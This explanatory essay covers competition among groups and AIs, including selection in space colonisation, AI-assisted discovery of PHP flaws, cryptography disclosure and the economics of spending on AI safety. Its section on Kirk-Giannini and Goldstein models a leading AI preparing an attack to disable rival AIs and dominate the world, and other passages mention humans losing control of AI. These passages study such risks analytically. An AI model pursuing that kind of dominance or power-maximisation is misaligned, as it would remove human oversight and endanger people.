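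Carlsmith's most worrying example is the power-maximising group. A group that wants to fill the universe with paperclips, a standard example of a pointless goal, needs metal to make them, so it would rather not waste any. A power-maximising group values growth and consumption for their own sake. If burning all of a galaxy's resources would get it to the next galaxy 1% faster, it would burn them, and the humane group would have to do the same or fall behind.

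Such a group may also enjoy having weapons. To see how this changes an arms race, take the contest over a prize of 100 at m = 1, where two ordinary sides spend 25 each. Suppose the rival likes arms so much that a unit costing 1 feels as if it costs only 0.5, or 0.1:

| What a unit of arms feels like to the rival | Humane group spends | Rival spends | Humane group's share of the prize | Humane group clears | Least the rival would accept to disarm |
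|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 22 | 44 | 33% | 11 | 44 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 83 | 9% | 1 | 83 |

Carlsmith says no agreement can prevent an arms race with a rival that loves weapons. In the table, this seems true only of an extreme rival. In the last row, both sides would still gain if they disarmed and the humane group took 10 instead of 1. Agreement becomes impossible when the rival values weapons at least as much as the resources it spends on them, because then it gains nothing by giving them up.

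That rival would spend everything it had. If it had 100 to spend, the humane group would do best to spend nothing and give up the prize. But if each unit of defence counted for as much as three units of attack, the humane group would do best to spend 24, keeping 42% of the prize for a net gain of 18. An advantage in defence can therefore protect part of the group's share when an agreement can't.

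Carlsmith admits to choosing the rival for its advantages. It would be surprising if no possible values made a group more competitive than humane ones do, but someone would also have to create a group with those values and let it grow. There may be no single most competitive kind of group, since one that wins in some conditions may lose in others.

### What a small gap in growth does

A rival does not need a war to gain ground if it consumes less and reinvests more. Suppose both groups earn a 6% return on what they own. The rival reinvests all of it and grows at 6% a year, while the humane group spends one point on living well and grows at 5%. If they start with 99 and 1, the ratio between them after t years is

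99 × (1.05 / 1.06)^t

The two are equal after about 485 years. The table gives the humane group's share for this rival and for two others:

| Years | Rival grows at 5.1% | Rival grows at 6% | Rival grows at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98.9% | 97.5% | 49% |
| 200 | 98.8% | 93.7% | 1% |
| 485 | 98.4% | 50% | Almost 0% |
| 1,000 | 97.5% | 0.8% | Almost 0% |

With a one-point gap, the humane group loses only 1.5 percentage points of its share in the first century but nearly all of it within a millennium. The humane group's wealth still grows about 19 billion-fold by the time the rival catches up. A group that cares about how its members live, and is safe from attack, might not mind losing its lead.

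Growth on that scale needs resources that may not exist. If expansion stopped once the humane group had grown a millionfold, after about 283 years, it would still hold 87% of the wealth. If both groups' growth sped up in the same proportion, expansion would end sooner but this share would not change. The share depends on how many times wealth can double before all the resources are taken. The humane group is still well ahead after 20 doublings, but its rival draws level after 34.

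After expansion stops, the humane group also has to keep what it holds. If it can defend its 87% with a small part of its resources, it can start spending the rest on good lives. If it can't, the rival can go on investing in weapons, and the humane group has to keep up indefinitely.

A humane group could also avoid the gap by copying its rival, reinvesting everything now and consuming later. But if it put off living well for centuries, it would sacrifice many generations for their descendants, who might by then be used to saving and no longer want to stop.

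### Selection among colonists

The economist Robin Hanson expected competition in space to reward speed above everything else. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonists who settle around a star, build up resources, and launch "seeds" towards other stars. The first seed to reach an empty star keeps it. If colonists differ in their values and nobody controls them all, the most distant settlements eventually belong to those who sustain the highest average speed.

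At this frontier, colonists use nearly all their resources for travel. If a star's resources can launch a million seeds, colonists do best by sending them so far or so fast that on average only one survives to found a new colony. If two survived, the colonists could have travelled a little faster and still kept up their numbers, and a rival would have done so. Colonists who held back resources for a pleasant life would fall behind. But Hanson also found that colonists might leave large regions almost empty, with plenty of unused resources, because they would gain more by moving on quickly. A slower group might be able to live well there.

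In 2004, Nick Bostrom raised a similar worry about minds. He pointed out that people enjoy play, art and conversation partly because these helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and that they may not always help. Assadi explains in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that digital minds could copy and modify themselves to work better, and might lose whatever did not help them compete. In Bostrom's most extreme case, they would stop having conscious experiences. This would be a much greater loss than that caused by the selection among historical societies described earlier, because members of those societies could still enjoy things such as festivals.

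Carl Shulman gave the main reply in 2012. A colonising probe has to carry an AI, star maps and a huge store of technical knowledge. An instruction to create happy lives after the race might add only a billionth to this data and slow the probe by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, it would fall a hundredth of a light year behind a power-maximising probe, a gap that would matter far less than bad luck with dust or meteorites.

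Suppose two groups start 10 light years apart, travel at constant speeds, and keep whatever they reach first. The faster one eventually surrounds the slower one, whose territory is then a ball roughly

10 / (fraction by which it is slower)

light years across. With a penalty of a trillionth, this is 10 trillion light years, much more than anyone could reach, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away too quickly. The slower group would get almost half of everything. With a penalty of 1%, it would get a ball 1,000 light years across, about a hundredth of the width of our galaxy.

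Shulman's conclusion therefore depends on the humane group matching its rival in everything except the extra data. Shulman accepts that the group would have to burn resources for speed at first, but expects it to stop as unclaimed stars run low, because there would soon be none left to race for. It could keep almost half of what remained, although much might already be gone. Hanson agrees that a group could do this if it had enough patience and self-control.

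Selection also needs many generations. Suppose a humane group starts with a 99% share and leaves 1% fewer descendants than its rival in each generation. Its share is still 98.9% after ten generations, but only 0.4% after a thousand. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's short hops between stars, which allow many generations, with a model of long-range settlement with only a few. If probes can fly directly to distant galaxies, selection may have little time to change anyone's values.

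The data must also stay accurate. Shulman notes that computers can compare copies and correct errors, so an instruction can last much longer than a gene. But an exact copy of a goal helps only if the system that receives it understands it the same way. A group that keeps building more capable AIs has to check this each time, while a rival that doesn't care about its successors' values can skip the work. It is unclear how much work this takes, but it could easily slow the group by more than a trillionth.

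### Whether defence wins in space

If a group can defend its holdings with few resources, it needs to match its rivals only until everything is taken. Assadi gives a historical parallel. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers from good land on the continents, but some islanders, such as the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life without having to outcompete farmers, who could not yet cross the sea. That protection lasted only until ships improved, and anyone who expects protection in space to last longer would need a reason.

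Distance is the best reason to think that groups with humane values can keep their share. An attacker has to carry everything across light years, while a defender can use the energy and materials of a whole star. The group that arrives first might therefore need only a small fraction of its resources for defence, unless the attacker sends far more. Over tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will also separate groups of galaxies until nothing can pass between them.

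In a reply to Carlsmith, one critic put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80%, and concluded that unrestrained competition with power-maximising groups would reduce the future's value by about 20%. This assumes that all of the value is kept if defence has the advantage and all of it is lost otherwise. The critic argued only briefly for the 80% figure, and nobody has experience of war in space.

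The most efficient structures for collecting a star's energy might be huge, fragile and too slow to dodge an attack. A defender would then have to use less efficient ones and give up some of the energy it could have collected. There may also be weapons that can destroy a rival's resources but not capture them. Some physicists think that empty space could collapse into a different state, and that the collapse would spread at nearly the speed of light. If anyone could trigger this, a group with few resources could destroy everyone's, however well each star was defended.

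Easy defence also doesn't stop the race for unowned stars. Hanson assumes that the first to arrive keeps a star, and leaves out differences in how hard it is to defend, yet colonists in the model still put nearly all their resources into speed. If anything, secure ownership makes arriving first more valuable. So defence can protect a humane group's share after the race, but preventing waste during the race requires an agreement or a rule.

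### Groups that keep relying on humans

All this assumes that the humane group's AIs keep working for its people. Carlsmith thinks humans will eventually be uncompetitive at almost all kinds of work, but that their values could still compete. Parents who hire a guard for their children don't have to be good at fighting. Similarly, AIs could do the work and the fighting while humans decided what goals these served.

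Jan Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this separation would be stable in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. Once AIs can do these jobs, that reason weakens, and a group that keeps relying on humans falls behind one that doesn't. A small rival would need centuries to catch up if relying on humans lowered the group's growth rate by one percentage point, but only about 100 years if it lowered it by five (see the table above).

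The group can avoid this disadvantage by replacing its own people, but those people then depend on institutions that no longer need them. A state that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has more reason to please those companies than to please its citizens. It might hold 99% of the world's resources and use little of them for its citizens. Laws and constitutions could prevent this, but citizens would have to secure them while they still had bargaining power. Christiano's argument covers only the share that the group keeps, not who within the group will benefit.

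### Restraining competition from above

Assadi identifies three things that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong agreements among several powers, or a lasting advantage for defence. If at least one is necessary, the chance that competition decides is at least the chance that all three are missing. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of no world government, a 60% chance of no strong agreements if there is no government, and a 50% chance of no lasting defensive advantage if both are missing. The result is

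0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 18%

These numbers are only an example. Assadi gives no estimate and argues only that a person would have to be very confident in one of the three to dismiss the danger.

Modern life may make the danger look smaller than it is. Most countries can keep customs and laws that put them at some disadvantage, because they are far richer than survival requires and because technology changes too quickly for competition to eliminate the less efficient ones. Assadi warns that both conditions could end if growth and invention reach their limits.

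Hanson (2008) argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the kind of colonists who fill space depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. Bostrom proposed a single authority powerful enough to stop harmful competition. Carlsmith also thinks the best futures would probably require considerable restraint, such as a ban on creating power-maximising AIs, or limits on military build-up and space settlement.

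Carlsmith also finds this frightening, because an authority strong enough to enforce such limits everywhere could prevent any change it disliked. It would have to watch for competition inside its own ranks as well as among its subjects. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that a global dictatorship could be unusually stable, because its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with and it could stagnate without falling behind a rival. A government without competitors might also decay.

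Concentrated power leaves billions of people dependent on the goodwill of a few rulers they cannot replace, even if those rulers are generous. A defender could reply that, with advanced AI, generosity would take only a small share of rulers' resources. If rulers controlled almost all production, a few who cared even slightly about everyone else could give them excellent lives.

Whether central rule is worth the risk of tyranny depends on how bad unrestrained competition would be. Suppose good central rule would achieve 95% of what the future could be worth and tyranny 5%. If competition would achieve 80%, as the critic's estimate implies, central rule is better only if the chance of tyranny is below 17%. If competition would achieve 60%, that threshold rises to 39%. Competition might do less harm than its critics fear. Carlsmith notes that even power-maximising groups would need intelligence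 and technology, and might be conscious, though their lives could be very bad.

Agreements among several powers avoid some of these dangers, and Assadi thinks they may be more promising than a world government. A power-maximising group would not join, but the others could still act together to keep it small. Doing so is far easier early on. In the example with growth rates of 5% and 6%, the rival holds only 2.5% of all resources after a century but half after 485 years.

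The members would also have to trust each other. They could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke the agreement, or jointly build robots to enforce it. But software can be made to cheat in ways that are hard to spot. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest based on nuclear disarmament had to write inspection software that did this. The winning program could identify an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, which would have let a country claim credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

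## AI on both sides of software attack and defence

Most software flaws are accidents. Whoever finds one can repair it or use it to break in, and attackers and defenders now both use AI to search for flaws. The rivals are companies, criminals and states. They usually fight over money, data and working services rather than territory, but they face the same choice between prosperity and defence.

### More searching on both sides

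In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe ask what happens when both sides search harder. Suppose a program contains N flaws, the attacker finds A of them, and the defender finds and repairs D. If the two searches are independent, the attacker can expect to hold

A × (N − D) / N

flaws that the defender has missed. With 100 flaws, and both sides finding the same share s, this is 100s(1 − s). The last column assumes that each side has the same chance, s, of finding any given flaw.

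| Share each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows | Chance that it knows at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 25 | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 9 | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

When attackers and defenders each find only a small share of a program's flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so more searching by both sides helps the attacker. Once each side finds more than half, the attacker increasingly finds flaws that the defender has already repaired. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that defenders gain little by searching, because an attacker is unlikely to find the same flaws. That is true when each side finds 10% of the flaws, because the defender then repairs only one in ten of those the attacker finds, but when each side finds 99%, the defender repairs 98 of every 99.

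If one flaw is enough to break in, though, the defender needs to find nearly every flaw. Halving the number the attacker knows about may make no practical difference.

In Dal Bó and colleagues' model, a challenger could always match a richer settler by attacking harder. In software, a defender that repairs 99 of 100 flaws leaves the attacker at most one, however much the attacker spends. A defender rich enough to pay for a nearly complete search can therefore become almost completely safe.

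Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of invasion. Suppose a border has ten crossing points with room for one unit of troops at each, and an attacker needs more than twice the defender's force to break through at any of them. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. If each side has 1 unit of troops, 0.8 units get through. This rises to 1.2 units if each side has 2 or 3, and falls to zero if each has 5.

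The pattern holds only if the defender can cover every point of attack. A warship can't do this with interceptor missiles. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting its target and both sides fire 10 missiles, two get through on average. If both fire 100, 20 get through, so larger budgets on both sides help the attacker.

Better AI has the same effect as both sides spending more, because each can find more flaws for the same money. Whether this now favours attackers or defenders depends on what share of the flaws they already find, and nobody knows how many there are. According to a count by the researcher Jerry Gamblin, quoted in The Blaze's *A huge vulnerability* (2026), the first 100,000 published flaws took eighteen and a half years, while 100,000 took 322 days in 2026. Publication is now about 21 times as fast, but the count doesn't show how many flaws remain. The model also leaves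 out the new flaws in code that people and AI systems keep writing.

Garfinkel and Dafoe add that attackers and defenders may find more of the same flaws when they use automated tools than when people do the searching, which would help defenders. If each side finds 50 flaws and 40 of them are the same, the attacker has 10 that the defender missed, compared with 25 if only half were the same. Similar thinking was a weakness in the Colonel Blotto tournament because an opponent could prepare for it, but a defender searching for flaws benefits from thinking like the attacker.

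### Whether the defence is ready in time

A flaw is useful to an attacker only until the defender repairs it, so speed matters too. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft called *The Polarity Problem*, use timing to ask whether one powerful AI would end up dominating the world or several would survive. Their model has three quantities: the time the leading AI needs to prepare an attack, the time its rival needs to prepare a defence, and the rival's lag behind the leader. An attack permanently disables any rival without a defence. The leader can therefore dominate if

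attack time < lag + defence time

If the leader needs 30 days to prepare an attack, a rival that starts 15 days later and needs 3 days to prepare a defence is ready after 18 days and survives. If the attack takes 6 days and the rival starts 60 days later, the leader can strike long before the rival starts its defence. A rival that prepares a defence as fast as the leader prepares an attack still loses if it starts a day late.

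Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assign probabilities to them. In one illustration, they expect the lag to last months and attacks and defences to take days, which gives the leader at least a 92% chance of being able to dominate. The figure is high mostly because they assumed a long lag. If several companies develop similar systems at the same time, the lag may be much shorter.

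A leader that could win might still hold back. A failed attack could bring retaliation or end valuable trade, and an AI that isn't sure it is ahead has to worry about being attacked first. Having more rivals also discourages attack. If the leader has an independent 90% chance of defeating each of five rivals, it has a 59% chance of defeating them all. But the chances would not be independent if the rivals ran similar software, because one attack might then disable all five.

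Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world in which several AIs survive. If a tenth of AIs share human values, a single winner has a 10% chance of sharing them, while a large group of survivors would probably include some AIs that do. This helps humans only if those AIs are strong enough to protect them, and people could still die in wars between the other AIs.

### Attack and defence that build up over time

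Real attackers and defenders keep improving instead of preparing one attack and one defence. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model this with a pair of equations that resemble Richardson's. The attacker's capability is a, and P is the prevention the defender has built up:

a' = a(μe^(−θP) − δ)

P' = π − ξa

The attacker's capability grows at a rate μ and decays at a rate δ. Prevention leaves fewer targets worth attacking, which slows that growth by an amount that depends on θ. The defender adds prevention at a rate π, while each unit of attacker capability opens new weaknesses at a rate ξ.

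With Nagaraj and Lee's example values, the two sides balance when the attacker's capability is 0.6 and the defender's prevention is 1.61, but any small disturbance upsets the balance. The attacker's capability fades away if it starts below 0.6 against prevention above 1.61, and grows without limit if it starts above 0.6 against prevention below 1.61. If the defender adds prevention twice as fast, the balance point for capability rises from 0.6 to 1.2. An investment in prevention can therefore decide the outcome if it is made early, but may achieve nothing if it is made later.

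Nagaraj and Lee also compare two ways to spend on defence. Detecting attacks costs more every year because it has to keep up with the attacker. If detection costs 0.5 in the first year, the attacker improves at a rate g, and the defender discounts future costs by 10% a year, the total cost is

0.5 / (0.1 − g)

This is 5 if the attacker never improves, 10 if it improves by 5% a year, and 50 if it improves by 9%. Removing a dangerous function, such as an AI agent's power to move money, costs 2 in the example however fast the attacker improves.

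That result follows almost directly from the assumption that removal is permanent. It also applies only to functions that people can do without. A bank, for example, can't protect its payments by abolishing them. A budget of 8 covers detection only while the attacker improves by less than 3.75% a year. Nagaraj and Lee say that no finite budget would be enough above that rate, but by their formula a budget of 10 is enough at 5%. They chose the numbers as illustrations, and the defender's AI doesn't improve separately in the model, so the model is weak evidence about which side AI helps more.

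### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a free programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Researchers found several worrying bugs in it in 2024, but nobody could see how to exploit them. The bugs went unfixed as a result, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026). In August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif used an OpenAI model to find a way to take over servers. A consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* stressed that a human had decided where to look.

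Calif told PHP's maintainers privately, as is normal practice. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* explains that a closed circle of maintainers, hosting companies and security firms gets advance notice so that protection is ready when the fix comes out. If anyone in the circle discloses the details early, everyone outside it is exposed. This time the details leaked about two days early, and Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that a security firm broke the embargo by accident. The maintainers rushed out a fix on October 21.

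*AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (Richter, 2026) reports that Amazon had already seen an attempted attack on one of its decoy servers on October 17. Working attack code was circulating about twelve hours before the repair. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands in the two hours after it, and eventually millions.

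Governments told website owners to install the patch or disconnect their sites. London's Metropolitan Police, several Dutch government services and Australia's cyber security agency took sites offline. The site the Australian agency took offline carried its advice on the flaws. The Indian Express' *What is PHP2Shell* (2026) also lists Japan's Finance Ministry and the Port of Rotterdam.

About three weeks later, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Some experts concluded that the danger had been exaggerated, because breaking into a live website proved much harder than demonstrating the attack. Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the response was an overreaction. We can't tell from the low number of break-ins, because shutdowns, filters and quick repairs would also have kept it low, and some victims may not have noticed yet. Similarly, when no war happens, it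 is hard to tell how much an army helped to prevent one.

The Indian Express also reports that another company, Wiz, said it had found the flaws with AI tools. If the two teams worked independently, this supports the idea that AI searches overlap. It also means that an attacker with similar tools might have found the flaws before October.

### Who was protected and who was late

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. But the PHP flaws remained useful on every server whose owner had not installed the patch. Yoshimasa's *PHPの脆弱性対応の舞台裏、今後選ばれる技術の条件とは* cites a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that 48% of PHP sites were still unpatched after three days.

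In the model, the number of flaws an attacker can use depends heavily on how many repairs sites install. Suppose researchers and attackers each independently find 90 of 100 flaws, but a typical site installs only half the repairs. The attacker then has about 50 usable flaws against that site, compared with 9 if the site had installed every repair. Attackers can also study a published repair to find the flaw it fixes, so sites that are slow to install it become easier to attack than they were before its release.

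Large companies had some clear advantages. The makers of WordPress, the most widely used software for building websites, were involved before the announcement, and Cloudflare had filters ready hours before it. But these firms also protected many small customers. The French article *Le manque de personnel et de financement explique la récente secousse* reproduces a message that WordPress.com sent customers the day after the repair came out, telling them they were already safe. A small blog with a well-prepared host may therefore have been safer than a ministry that ran its own servers.

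Customers of other hosts had to wait for their provider. Tom's Hardware reports that almost 73% of PHP installations used versions that the maintainers no longer supported, so their owners had no official repair to install. Some suppliers adapted the repair for older versions. Yoshimasa describes engineers at well-run firms working through the night, while less experienced firms struggled even to download the repair.

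The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, hosts many tools that volunteers maintain themselves. It couldn't guarantee that all of them had the repair, and one unsafe tool could endanger the others (*Impact of PHP vulnerabilities on Wikimedia Cloud Services*, 2026). So it took the whole service offline, including programs that fight vandalism on Wikipedia.

Wealth seems to have helped mainly where someone had already spent it on maintenance or a good provider. It also makes a shutdown easier to bear, since a police force can manage a day without its website better than a shop that sells only online. However, this evidence is indirect, because none of the counts separates rich owners from poor ones.

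The maintainers themselves had very few resources. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. Nagaraj and Lee's explanation is that each firm pays only for the prevention that reduces its own losses. Suppose a break-in at one firm also causes losses at ten connected firms, each 5% as large as its own. In their model, the firm should then invest in about 50% more prevention than it would choose for itself. Thousands of rich companies can depend on the same free software while each leaves others to pay for its upkeep.

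Funding for software security tends to come after a disaster. OpenSSL, free software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, was receiving less than $2,000 a year in donations when researchers discovered a serious flaw called Heartbleed in 2014. Large companies then set up a fund for such projects. Jervis argued that a state can safely wait to arm if attackers need a long time to conquer it, but PHP's users had only hours to defend themselves.

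### Secrecy about weaknesses in cryptography

Weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, can take many years to repair because the methods are built into billions of devices. An attacker can also record encrypted messages now and read them once a weakness becomes known.

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that they had restricted access to weaknesses found with their AI models and were adding safeguards to stop the models from helping people develop new attacks. They had informed the US government and said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency wanted them to pause the research, but the statement announced no pause.

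Secrecy gives defenders more time only while nobody else makes the same discovery. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because discoveries may not stay within one country or a few companies. Secrecy also extends the inequality seen in the PHP case, because governments and companies that know about a weakness can start replacing the affected systems while everyone else has to trust that they will hear about it in time.

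### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a more general remedy in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He wants to speed up technologies that help defenders much more than attackers, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and software that computers can check for errors. He calls this d/acc, for "defensive acceleration". The d also stands for "decentralised", because he wants people to be safe without relying on a central authority, which would avoid the risk of tyranny that worries Carlsmith.

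Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that new inventions have seldom shifted the balance between attack and defence, citing the lack of a clear long-run trend in death rates from war. O'Keefe, in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, replies that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. Few people die if attack is so easy that victims surrender at once, or if both sides are too frightened to start a war. Even if the balance has been stable, this may be because defenders kept investing in new protection, which Buterin recommends.

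*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a strong advantage, because a few weapons are enough to deter attack. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they need many weapons to keep the peace and any war is large. When attack has a very strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be quick and less damaging, so a small shift towards defence could leave states worse off than no shift. This result may not apply to websites, because their owners, unlike states, mostly can't attack each other.

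In a follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin accepted that better defences may not arrive in time if AI advances quickly. He suggested making people legally liable for harm caused by AI, and preparing a way to cut the world's computing power by 90% or more for a year or two in an emergency. Such a cut would slow both attackers and defenders, and somebody would have to control it, which is hard to reconcile with decentralisation.

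It is also hard to say which technologies are defensive. The AI that found the PHP flaws for Calif could have found them for a criminal. Tools that install repairs on neglected servers look safer, because attackers have less use for them and slow installation was much of the problem in October. But automatic installation can also spread an attack. A stranger won the trust of the exhausted volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a widely used program for compressing data, and planted a secret way in. If every server had installed that version automatically, those that updated fastest would have been exposed first.

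## How much a rich society would pay for safety

Many companies that relied on PHP could easily have paid for its upkeep but left that to others. Similarly, advanced AI could make a society rich enough to afford far better protection of every kind, and that society might still choose not to buy it. Economists study this choice by asking how much income people would give up to reduce a risk of death.

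### What it is worth to remove a 1% risk

American government agencies value each death that a safety measure prevents at about $10 million. This "value of a statistical life" means roughly that 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a danger that would otherwise kill one of them, not that anyone would agree to die for $10 million.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones applies this value to the risk that AI kills everyone, either because someone uses it to design a virus or because humans lose control of it. At $10 million a life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. US output per head is about $85,000 a year, so an average American would give up more than a year's income. Such a large payment can be reasonable because it protects all the years a person has left, perhaps forty or more. It comes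 to about 6% of income a year if spread over 20 years, or about 12% if spread over ten.

Societies have made sacrifices on this scale. In the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States lost nearly 4% of its output, largely because people cut back their activity to avoid a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population. Jones claims only that people give up a lot of income when they see a danger of this size, not that this was the right amount.

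The argument gives no weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, make a similar case for preventing catastrophes in general. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on prevention, and that democratic governments cannot base policy on the value of the far future because that would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

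People would pay at most $100,000 each to remove the whole risk, but nobody is offering a way to do that. Spending 1% of output for ten years would cost each American about $8,500. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending would be worthwhile only if it cut each person's risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points.

### How well the money works

Jones's model turns this into a budget. A society spends a share s of its output on safety every year until the danger arrives, and its risk is then

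risk = (1 − φ)δ + φδ × e^(−ks)

Here δ is the risk if it spends nothing, φ is the fraction of the risk that money can remove, and k measures how well the money works. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, the danger arrives in ten years, money can remove half the risk, and spending an entire year's output would remove half of that half. The table gives the model's recommendations when one of these assumptions changes:

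| Assumption changed | Share of output to spend each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's output removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's output removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |

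Recommended spending is highest when the money works moderately well, because most of it is wasted if it works badly and a smaller amount is enough if it works very well. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, including risks between 0% and 2%. On average the best share was 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly those where the risk was low or the money achieved little.

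These shares are too high, because the model counts the safety gained from ten years of spending but the cost of only one year. By Jones's calculation, removing all the removable risk in the baseline is worth 60% of one year's output. But spending 15.8% a year for ten years costs 158% of a year's output and removes only two-thirds of that risk. If the model counted all ten years of cost, the baseline society should spend nothing, because even the first 1% a year would cost 10% of a year's output over the decade and buy safety worth only about 4%.

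With the full cost included, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. The best share of output to spend is 8.3% for a risk of 5%, and 15.8% for a risk of 10%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Heavy spending is therefore still justified for anyone who accepts these estimates, although they were not limited to the next decade. The abstract of Jones's published chapter still says that spending at least 1% of output a year can be justified in most of the scenarios it considers, but that conclusion now looks doubtful for risks as low as 1%.

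In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that a government acting for everyone's benefit would pay at least 10% of consumption every year to make a good outcome certain, even if it accepted the low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Like Jones's $100,000, this is a maximum price for complete safety.

Estimates of what safety costs differ widely. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that starts with 50% of its computing power in research on more capable models, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. In one scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety cuts the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, while customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. If this were roughly right, safety would be far cheaper than in Jones's baseline, where spending a year of national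 output removes a quarter of the risk. But Gan took the risks from a scenario and Jones chose round numbers, so neither has measured how much a given amount of spending reduces risk.

### Why richer societies may want more safety

Jones's baseline uses today's income. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner ask what happens as a society keeps growing richer and its technology more dangerous. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), a society could consume A if it ignored safety. It actually consumes a share x of this and gives up the rest, either by paying for protection or by banning profitable but dangerous technologies. The risk of catastrophe each year is

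risk = d × A^α × x^β

where d is a constant. In their main illustration, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles A, the risk doubles, but if the society then consumes only half of what it could, the risk falls to a quarter of that. The society consumes as much as before and faces half the original risk. This works because β is greater than α, which means that sacrifices can reduce risk faster than new technology raises it. If they couldn't, the only way to avoid an eventual catastrophe would be to reduce consumption towards zero.

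Whether a society wants to give up consumption for safety depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with a number, γ. If γ is 1.5, an extra dollar is worth about a third as much to people once their consumption has doubled. Giving up 1% of consumption then reduces welfare by only about a third as much in a society ten times as rich. If γ is 1, the welfare loss is the same in both societies, and if γ is 0.5, it is about three times as large in the richer one.

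The society can survive in the long term only if γ is greater than 1. In that case, giving up a given percentage of consumption hurts less as people grow richer, while staying alive becomes more valuable, so the society devotes a growing share of its output to safety. Early on, it is poor enough to accept new dangers in return for growth, so the risk rises. Later, the risk falls fast enough for the society to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is exactly 1, the risk falls too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe, and if γ is lower, the risk settles at a constant level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate in research on saving and growth.

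A society can become very safe in this way without becoming poor. With the example values, technology grows by 2% a year and consumption eventually grows by 0.8%. After a century at these rates, the share consumed has fallen by 70%, but consumption has more than doubled. The yearly risk has fallen by about a third.

The same example starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and reaches a yearly risk of 0.1% today. Even then, the best policy is to spend nothing on safety for about another 25 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that spending starts suddenly because the formula is simple, and that a small change would make it start earlier. The model is therefore better evidence about the direction of spending than about when it should start.

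They also argue that faster growth usually makes survival more likely, because people become willing to pay for safety sooner. In the example, jumping ten years ahead today raises the chance of survival from 65% to almost 66%. A 2025 version of the paper finds that the safest growth rate is typically above zero. But the argument assumes that governments choose the best policy, and the conclusion can change if the danger comes from developing new technologies quickly rather than from having them.

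### When the danger is a rival

Unlike a virus or a faulty AI system, a rival may respond to a society's safety spending by raising its own budget. In a 2019 forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that fear of being conquered can drive spending on war and dangerous technology however rich people are. If two societies both double their arms, their chances against each other may stay the same, as in the earlier contests over a prize. Wealth can make this worse, because richer people would miss the money less and so are willing to spend more of it on an arms race.

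Other kinds of protection help everyone, including rivals. A system that detects new diseases early, or research that makes AI easier to control, may save people in every country, whoever pays for it. Economists call these public goods, and each country would prefer the others to fund them.

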